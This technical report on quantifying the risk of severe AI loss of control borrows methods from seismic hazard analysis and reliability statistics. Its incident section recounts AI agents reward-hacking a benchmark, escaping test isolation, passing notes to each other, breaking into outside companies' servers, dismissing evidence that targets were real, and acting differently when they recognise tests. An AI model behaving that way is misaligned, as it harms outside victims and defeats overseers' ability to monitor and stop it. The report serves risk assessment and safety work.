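# Setting safety requirements for AI failures that have never been observed

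## What has been observed and what has not

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, limit or stop what an AI system does. Mild cases are familiar. Nobody has yet observed a severe case, in which an AI system does damage on the scale of a major disaster before anyone can halt it, but lawmakers have begun to write rules about it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, describe several of these rules. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

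Precautions of this kind cost money immediately. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold in late August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the cost significant but gives no figure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and that its product teams stopped developing most new features. If such measures succeed, nobody can point to the disaster they prevented.

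For decades, earthquake engineers have set binding requirements for shaking stronger than any measured at the site, and they have written procedures for deciding what level of shaking to design for. How much of this practice AI regulators can borrow depends first on how they define loss of control and on what has been observed so far.

### Degrees of losing control

The two most widely backed definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a failure must be. The EU Code covers cases in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets the EU definition, because its user could not reliably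 direct it. It falls far short of the Report's definition, because the user can switch it off.

Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and the usual example is human extinction. Stix and colleagues based the line between the first two grades on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They say that none of their boundaries is exact.

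The literature behind the grades is thin. The Apollo team extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, and only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Those estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, so none of the 12 falls in the deviation grade. The team also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a huge, brief disaster from a modest one that is impossible to end.

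Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) disagree with the starting point of this approach. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people lose control when they can no longer get what they want, such as a dependable food supply, and AI could disrupt that without any AI system gaining control of anything. People can therefore lose control to systems far below superhuman ability, and Chin and colleagues say this potential has existed for a long time. Their definition probably captures better what people fear, but it is much harder to regulate by, because a requirement about frequency needs countable events, and a slow erosion of human influence has no date and no obvious size. For a related reason, the Apollo team left gradual disempowerment out of its scope because the nature of that risk is uncertain.

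A dollar threshold is a crude but workable way to define events so that they can be counted. In this report, an event is a severe loss of control if it causes at least $1 billion of damage, and a smaller incident or near miss is a precursor if it shares part of its cause with the severe event. By December 2026 there were many possible precursors.

### The record as of December 2026

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI's own test systems. In May 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) in environments meant to isolate them from one another and, in many cases, from the internet. Some agents found that they could leave each other notes in a shared internal service for installing software, and some used the same service to get online. An internal team noticed both in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged the agents'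 activity, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which draws on the company's technical report. The service broke down under the load on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' notes, and resumed testing.

By July 8 the agents had a new board. They were assigned a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some agents, stuck on tasks that had no solution, looked for help elsewhere. Between July 10 and July 12 they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing its source. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging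 Face the next day, nine days after the agents first ran their own code on that company's servers.

The best source on the scale of the event is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because some activity is missing from the data, and because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

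Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late August.

The agents did all this to get a passing score. Most of them already had the string they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI traces the behavior to reward hacking (earning a high score by means the designers did not intend), which training had partly reinforced. The agents also persisted with tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents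 adopted goals from one another too, and one agent with misgivings went ahead after another posted its approval. OpenAI had also run these tests without the protections of its public products and without the monitoring that, by its own later estimate, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and says that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The same account describes models as approaching the level at which "real loss of control" could happen, so the company evidently does not count the incident as real loss of control. Of the two consensus definitions, the incident surely meets the EU's, because for more than a week the staff neither directed the agents nor knew that they needed stopping. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the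 staff could end the runs once they knew.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside test partner. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the registry removed it. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by publication, and neither had noticed anything.

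In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, with models mistaking real systems for simulated ones. After closer study, it found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise.

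The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile reported another case on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs, this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and others that worked around access restrictions, sometimes on US government sites. All of these had minimal effect. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

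Wider tallies are hard to interpret. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory works from users' posts on X, and the Hugging Face story broke in July, so some of the increase may reflect people paying more attention.

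Statements from before July 2026 that AI agents had never escaped a test and attacked outsiders are now out of date. No failures at the upper end of the scale have been observed yet. None of the disclosures describes damage to outsiders anywhere near $1 billion, or an AI system that people tried and failed to stop permanently. In Apollo's terms, the disclosed incidents are all deviations, though some are alarming.

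The absence of observed failures at the upper end is less reassuring if detection is poor. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and the cases in which victims noticed nothing support this. A billion-dollar loss would be hard to overlook, but tracing it to an AI system might take a long time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from the company's previous rating of "very low", and gives the recent small incidents as the reason.

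### The earthquake comparison

Seismologists also work with records that may lack the most severe events. Instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century, while the largest earthquakes on many faults occur hundreds or thousands of years apart. A region's catalog of known earthquakes may include thousands of small ones but none large enough to bring down a hospital, yet engineers still have to design hospitals there to withstand one that large.

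Hazard is distinct from risk. Ice on a front step is a hazard, and the risk depends on who uses the door and how easily they break a hip. Similarly, seismic hazard is the shaking expected at a site, regardless of what is built there, and seismic risk is the harm that shaking would do to the buildings and people on it.

Engineers express hazard as an *annual frequency of exceedance*, the expected number of events per year at or above a stated severity. If a river has topped a garden wall five times in fifty years, the annual frequency for the height of that wall is about 0.1. If floods occur independently and at a steady rate λ, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). At this wall's rate of 0.1, the chance of at least one flood in ten years is about 63 percent.

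A *hazard curve* plots that frequency for every level of severity. A commuter's train might be more than five minutes late 60 times a year, more than half an hour late six times a year, and more than two hours late once every two years. Her curve falls steeply as the delays get longer. To estimate how often to expect a day-long delay, which she has never had, she must extend the curve past her last data point using a theory of why trains are late. For AI incidents, the horizontal axis could be dollars of damage. Severe loss of control begins at $1 billion, to the right of every recorded incident.

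Any such curve is uncertain in two ways. A player about to roll a borrowed die cannot know which face will come up, even if the die is fair. This randomness is called *aleatory variability*, and no amount of study removes it. The player may also not know whether the die is loaded. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and a few hundred rolls would greatly reduce it.

The 2026 incidents involved both chance and epistemic uncertainty. One of the Claude models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same episode, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. The uncertainty about why the models had behaved as they did was epistemic, since further study led Anthropic to change its explanation between July and September.

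Seismology is worth learning from because seismologists had to turn doubts like these into numbers that builders and regulators could act on. They wrote down how to extend a short earthquake catalog, how to question experts who disagree, and how to reflect that disagreement in the final figure. AI developers and their regulators face each of these tasks with far less practice.

The comparison with earthquakes has one large weakness. The forces that drive earthquakes hardly change over the life of a building, so last century's small shocks are evidence about the next century's large ones. AI models change every few months. In Anthropic's re-creation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Safeguards can change the hazard even more. OpenAI found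 that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of its public product. A building code, by contrast, lowers the risk without changing the earthquakes. AI agents can also get around safeguards. On July 8, the day OpenAI logged its software service as rebuilt, the agents found another way through it to the internet. A frequency estimated from the incidents of 2026 therefore applies to particular models under particular safeguards, and it may be out of date within months.

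## Defining the failure and reading a record that contains none

A frequency is a count of events divided by an amount of exposure. The $1 billion threshold determines which events count as severe loss of control, but it doesn't specify how to measure exposure or how an AI system would cause that much damage.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

Aviation engineers measure failures per hour of operation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that a function as critical as flight control may fail no more than once per billion working hours, and that no major AI framework it reviewed quantifies acceptable risk. An hourly rate suits a machine that works continuously. For software that acts only when called on, such as a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake, engineers usually count failures per decision, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity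 when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026).

AI agents have at least three candidate units: the task, the system-year and the model generation. A rate per task is the easiest to estimate because developers log tasks, but tasks vary widely in length. The Claude runs that ended in break-ins each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A system-year, meaning one deployed system running for one year, fits an annual requirement better. An analyst can convert between tasks and system-years. If an agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 system-years equals a limit of 1 in 100 million tasks. The model generation is the natural unit for flaws that arise in training, because every copy of the model shares them. But developers release only a few generations a year, so the count stays very small.

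Mixing units can make a published result useless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2 percent) had produced a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, though, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from those figures. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, adds that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

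The record also needs to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record a monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Assessors who made cautious assumptions to compensate could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI incident log that records only "agent reached the internet" has the same defect, because the agent might have looked up a manual or attacked a company.

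### Tracing how it would happen

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a likelihood means little without a causal story from the source of danger to the harm. Engineers can set out such a story in several ways. Suppose a developer lets an AI agent work on its own code, the agent makes a harmful change that spreads to customers, and staff send the stop command too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a late stop command in a similar setting that they reconstructed from public documents. The probabilities in the next three paragraphs are invented.

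A *fault tree* starts from the failure and works backward. Here, the failure occurs only if the agent attempts the harmful change, the access controls let it through, and the stop comes too late. The stop is late if the monitor misses the change, or if the monitor flags it and staff take too long to act. Suppose the agent makes such an attempt in 1 task in 1,000, the controls fail 1 time in 100, the monitor misses 10 percent of attempts, and staff are too slow in 10 percent of the cases it flags. The stop is then late 19 percent of the time, and multiplying the probabilities of the three events gives about 2 failures per million tasks.

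The multiplication is valid only if the steps do not share a cause. Anthropic found a case in which they did. It tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The reasoning that led the model to attack would also have caused the monitors to miss the attack, because it convinced them that the attack was taking place in a simulation. If every attempt were like that one, the monitor would miss all of them, and the result would rise about fivefold, to 10 per million.

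An *event tree* runs forward from a single starting event and branches at each safeguard. If agents gain forbidden internet access ten times a year, monitoring stops nine of the ten, and 1 in 100 of the rest goes on to do $1 billion of damage, the annual frequency of severe loss of control is 0.01, but nobody knows the real value of the 1 in 100. Each branch ends in its own level of damage, so an event tree can supply points for a hazard curve.

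*STPA*, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a search for unsafe commands. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller withheld it, gave it when it was harmful, gave it at the wrong time or ended it too soon. In Carlucci and colleagues' diagram, an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent all act, directly or indirectly, on the company's code. One unsafe command they identified is the oversight team shutting down the agent after it has done harm. The team may have understood the danger but had to wait for a decision procedure to finish, or the warning may have been sitting in a queue. No component has broken in either case. OpenAI's late detection of its July incident was this kind of delay.

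Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA because fault and event trees trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They also think that attempts to quantify loss of control fail at every stage, because there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic precedent, and no mature measure of a model's tendency to misbehave. Touzet and colleagues accept that the data are sparse but still want numbers, because regulators cannot compare a scenario described only in words with a limit on risk. They are right that someone must eventually put numbers in a tree if the requirement is stated as a frequency. STPA is most useful before that, for finding branches that the tree would otherwise lack. STPA cannot rank those branches, and Carlucci and colleagues decline to do so without a developer's internal data.

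### Which unseen failures to keep

An analyst could keep drawing such diagrams indefinitely, so a study needs a rule for what to leave out. A reasonable rule keeps an unobserved failure if someone can state its mechanism, people have seen each step happen separately, and no known barrier prevents the steps from combining.

In a severe version of the malicious package scenario, an agent publishes harmful code, the code spreads through thousands of companies, and nobody traces it in time. A Claude model has already published a malicious package, and outside systems ran it. OpenAI's staff learned late what their agents were doing, and malicious software written by people has caused billions of dollars of damage. The public registry's own security systems removed the Claude model's package, but Anthropic reports that this took roughly an hour, so the scenario should stay in the analysis. A scenario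 in which a translation program empties bank accounts can be left out if the program has no tools and no network connection, because it has no means of ordering a transfer.

Analysts disagree about whether to include a possible failure until someone rules it out or exclude it until evidence supports it. Those who would include it argue that a failure nobody has looked for leaves no evidence. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anyone who required evidence first would have left that combination out until models were breaking into real companies. Those who would exclude it argue that the possibilities are endless and guarding against each one costs money. Exclusion can also be well reasoned, as when Carlucci and colleagues dropped their own scenario of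 an agent smuggling out data through the side effects of its work because they found it unrealistic under the controls they had assumed.

The screening rule requires anyone who wants a failure included to supply the mechanism and the precedents. Opponents must then name the barrier to have it removed. That seems fair, but the rule will miss any disaster that includes a step with no precedent.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet recorded. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and five of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 5 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea, which dates from 1953, to AI failures. Its procedure gives an upper limit on the chance that the next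 run will contain a new kind of failure. A tester can check the limit after every run and stop when it is low enough. Ordinary limits do not allow this, because someone who keeps checking may stop when the limit is too low by chance. On records of real coding agents, the procedure gave tighter limits than the older method. However, it treats all new failures alike, even though a one-in-a-million failure could cost a billion dollars.

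### What zero failures prove

If a system has run *n* times without a severe failure, the simplest estimate of its failure probability is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that engineers have long considered this estimate inadequate for cautious decisions. A more useful figure is the highest failure probability that would not make the clean record surprising.

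If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 1 in 100. If the true probability were higher than this bound, 300 clean runs would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

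The same reasoning applies to operating time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 system-years, a developer needs about 30,000 system-years without a failure. No single system can run that long. A developer could run 30,000 copies for a year, but copies of one model tend to fail together. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each related group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 30,000 copies in one group and a correlation of only 0.01, the 30,000 system-years count as only about 100. The correction is approximate, but it shows that the extra copies may add little evidence.

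A clean test can still be strong evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have only a 0.5 percent chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a single harmful answer. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59 percent, so a clean result is only weak evidence against a rate that low.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if the agent keeps its progress when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task whose several steps an agent must complete in order. Testers try each step separately and see no successes. If each step succeeds with a small probability *p* and every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance that it completes *k* steps within *B* attempts is about *Bp*^*k*. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!.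 With four steps, 100 attempts and *p* at 1 in 1,000, keeping progress makes success about 40,000 times as likely.

In one of their examples, testers have an agent try each of a task's four steps ten times, and it always fails. If every failure erases the agent's progress, the testers can conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts. The OpenAI agents that left notes for one another were preserving progress this way, so the 10-attempt figure is probably the better guide for agents with shared storage.

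### How much the starting belief matters

Bayesian statistics with a standard prior does not avoid the 30,000 years. A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, the probabilities they assign to the possible failure rates before seeing the data, and updates it in proportion to how likely the observed results would be at each rate. If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, *n* clean trials again give an upper bound of almost exactly 3/*n*. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/*n*.

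The answers diverge when the priors are less neutral. Suppose a system fails on average either once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000, and it has run for 1,000 system-years without failing. The worse system had a 37 percent chance of producing that record, and the better one had a 99 percent chance. An optimist who initially put the probability of the worse system at 10 percent should now put it at 4 percent. A pessimist who started at 90 percent should still be at 77 percent. The record has narrowed the gap between them only from 80 percentage points to 73, and no AI model has run for more than a few years.

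Software engineers faced this problem three decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the reliability required of the most critical software was often at or beyond the limit of what anyone could achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone could demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some critical systems had prompted the paper. By the rule of three, showing that would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached an equally bleak conclusion and extended it to fault-tolerant software, which is built to keep working when a part of it fails. Both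 papers argue that testing alone cannot establish that critical software is safe enough, but neither implies that it is unsafe.

Strigini later helped to develop a partial answer, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Most assessors cannot justify a full prior, but they may be able to defend one statement about it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an assessor who is 90 percent confident that a self-driving car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death. The usual calculation, which ignores prior knowledge, requires 275 million. The assessor needs fewer miles because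 they only have to raise confidence from 90 to 95 percent. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence in the design goal needs 476 million miles.

The method makes the dependence on prior belief explicit and stops assessors from slipping in unjustified optimism, but they still have to justify the 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that engineers can check thoroughly, such as one that brings the car to a safe halt. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the isolation of its test environment. Few assessors could now defend 90 percent confidence in that isolation, because in 2026 it failed at OpenAI, where the agents found a way out, and at Anthropic, where someone had not closed the environment off.

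### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Smaller failures provide more data. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 2 per 100,000. A count this small depends heavily on chance. If incidents occur independently, it is consistent, at the 95 percent level, with an expected count of 0.6 to 8.8, or about 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs.

The runs were not independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than the range suggests. The three incidents involved six runs, all using exercises from one outside partner with the same unintended internet connection. Four of the six attacked the same company, whose name happened to match that of the exercise's fictional target. The right denominator is also uncertain. If only 1,000 of the runs had that connection, the incident rate among them would have been 3 per 1,000.

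The fourth incident was in a batch of transcripts that the first review had missed. In response, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, compared with 1 in 47,000 in the first review. The rate is lower mostly because the wider search included a lot of activity unrelated to hacking.

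Earthquake catalogs have similar gaps. Early networks had few instruments and missed small shocks that a modern network would record, which can make earthquakes seem to have become more common. Seismologists therefore estimate, for each magnitude, the date from which the catalog is complete, then count only the events after that date and divide by the years since. Anthropic's missing batch resembles a district without instruments. Its runs were missing from both the count and the denominator, so the first estimate was wrong only to the extent that the batch differed from the rest. An incident that reviewers looked at but failed to recognize would be worse, because its run would still be in the denominator. If reviewers recognize only half of all incidents, the true rate is twice the observed one.

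None of the 481 million transcripts contained a severe loss of control. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is about 6 per billion transcripts. However long a clean record is, the rule allows three events in the same amount of further activity. The record therefore does not rule out three disasters, each costing a billion dollars, in the next 481 million transcripts from Anthropic's models.

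### When the model changes

A failure-free record is evidence about the system that produced it, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it can count toward a new version. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original requirement. This is because the assessor had good reason to trust the old design but has only a vaguer belief that the new one is at least as good.

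Anthropic's experience is evidence against being 99 percent sure that a new AI model is no worse than the last. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. Claude Mythos 5, a later model, hardly changed its behavior when they made it clearer that its targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. On the related tests it looks like an outlier, worse than the models before and after it. Safeguards may also become less effective, because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, a company can replace its model overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. The old model's record is still relevant, since the new model shares methods, data and often test environments with it, but an assessor who simply adds the new model's runs to the old total is assuming with 100 percent certainty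 that the new model is no worse.

Test runs may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly deliberate, because the tests imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. Finding no failures on one mix of prompts sets no limit on the failure rate under another unless someone can show how the two mixes are related.

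A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with the company was that such awareness may have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, those runs don't show what the models would have done in a real environment.

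The rate of 2 per 100,000 may be far too high for Anthropic's public products, because the incidents occurred without the protections that those products include. The company found that one set of those protections would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The rate may also be far too low for an agent that works inside a developer's own network with a live internet connection and fewer safeguards.

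## Estimating events larger than any on record

Anthropic's test records give a rough idea of how often AI agents cause small failures, but setting a requirement for severe loss of control involves estimating the frequency of failures far larger than any on record. Seismologists have a standard calculation for this kind of problem, which combines estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur with estimates of how hard each would shake a given site.

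### The hazard calculation

In the 1960s, engineers often asked seismologists for a single number, such as the "maximum credible" shaking at a site. In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, Cornell (1968) objected that such numbers were ill-defined and didn't show how quickly the risk falls as the shaking gets stronger. Engineers need to know this to decide whether a stronger building is worth the money. Cornell's method, now called *probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, produces a hazard curve, which shows the probability that shaking will exceed each level.

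A worst case is also hard to identify. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, gives the example of a site where a moderate earthquake on a nearby fault would be worse for short buildings and a large one farther away would be worse for tall buildings. Even two places at the same distance from the same earthquake can shake very differently. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments 1 to 3 km from the fault rupture recorded accelerations from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

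The analyst begins by listing the sources that could shake the site. These are individual faults or, where nobody has mapped the faults, whole areas. For each source, the analyst estimates how many earthquakes it produces a year, how their magnitudes vary, and how far from the site they would occur. A *ground-motion model*, which seismologists fit to thousands of recordings, then gives the range of shaking to expect at each magnitude and distance. The last step is to add everything up:

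λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ P(shaking > x | mⱼ, rₖ) Pᵢ(mⱼ) Pᵢ(rₖ)

Here λ(x) is the annual frequency of shaking stronger than x, and νᵢ is the number of earthquakes a year from source i. Pᵢ(mⱼ) is the share of those earthquakes that have magnitude mⱼ, and Pᵢ(rₖ) is the share that occur at distance rₖ from the site. The analyst takes every combination of source, magnitude and distance, multiplies its frequency by the chance that it would shake the site harder than x, and sums the results. The analyst then repeats the sum for many values of x to trace the hazard curve.

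The first probability in the formula accounts for the scatter. Ground-motion models usually treat the logarithm of the shaking as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the chance of exceeding x is 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using a simple older model, Baker calculates that shaking from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake has a 4.3 percent chance of exceeding 1 g at 10 km and a 0.08 percent chance at 30 km.

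Suppose a site has one fault 10 km away that produces such an earthquake once a century, and a second fault 30 km away that produces one every ten years. The annual frequency of shaking above 1 g is 0.01 × 0.043 + 0.1 × 0.0008, or about 0.0005. This is about once in 2,000 years, which is longer than anyone has observed the site.

Cornell's original formula did not include this scatter. The first widely available computer program for the method introduced it, according to Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson (2004) in *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion*. Cornell's worked example did include a fault with no recorded earthquakes. He gave it the same activity rate as the example's other fault because their geology was similar.

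### From small earthquakes to large ones

Seismologists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes mostly from small ones. They rely on the *Gutenberg–Richter law*, a pattern that Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in 1944:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or above. The constant a reflects how active the region is, and b reflects how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. In most regions b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude.

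A region with 10 earthquakes a year at magnitude 3 or above should therefore have 1 a year at magnitude 4 or above, 0.1 at 5 and 0.01 at 6. The answer depends heavily on b, and increasingly so at larger magnitudes:

| Value of b | Magnitude 6 or above, per year | Magnitude 7 or above, per year | Magnitude 8 or above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
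| 1.2 | 0.0025 | 0.00016 | 0.00001 |

At magnitude 6, the estimates range from once in 25 years to once in 400. At magnitude 8, they differ by a factor of 100. The standard error of b is about b divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes, so an analyst needs roughly 100 earthquakes to estimate b to within 0.2 with 95 percent confidence. At 10 earthquakes a year, recording that many takes a decade.

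Recording more small earthquakes will not show whether the line stays straight for large ones. Cornell warned that there were too few large earthquakes to confirm that it does, or to confirm any other assumption about their relative frequency. Some seismologists think certain faults repeatedly produce large earthquakes of about the same size, called *characteristic earthquakes*, more often than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. On such a fault, an analyst who extended the line from the small earthquakes would underestimate the danger.

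### The largest possible earthquake

The law also sets no upper limit on magnitude. Yue, Tawn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating experts' belief in upper tail inference* that this conflicts with physics, because a region can store only a finite amount of seismic energy. Analysts therefore cut the line off at a *maximum magnitude*, the largest earthquake that a source can produce under present geological conditions. They cannot find this value just by fitting a Gutenberg–Richter line with a sharp cutoff to the catalog, because the best-fitting cutoff is always the largest earthquake already recorded.

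When a fault has been mapped, analysts usually start with its dimensions, because a longer rupture makes a larger earthquake. They must judge how much of the fault could break at once and whether neighboring segments could break with it. Bommer and Verdon, in *The Maximum Magnitude of Natural and Induced Earthquakes*, argue that a rupture of the whole fault, with an unusually high magnitude for its length, should be the top of a range of estimates rather than the only estimate.

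Prehistoric earthquakes can extend the record by thousands of years. Geologists dig trenches across a fault, date the layers and measure how far they have shifted. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, an earthquake about 77,000 years ago opened cracks along several faults and moved one of the faults by 1.3 meters. Volcanic ash then fell into the cracks. *Earthquake catalog for estimation of maximum earthquake magnitude* (Wheeler, 2014) collects prehistoric earthquakes from eastern North America, northwestern Europe and Australia, and it contributed to the 2014 US hazard maps.

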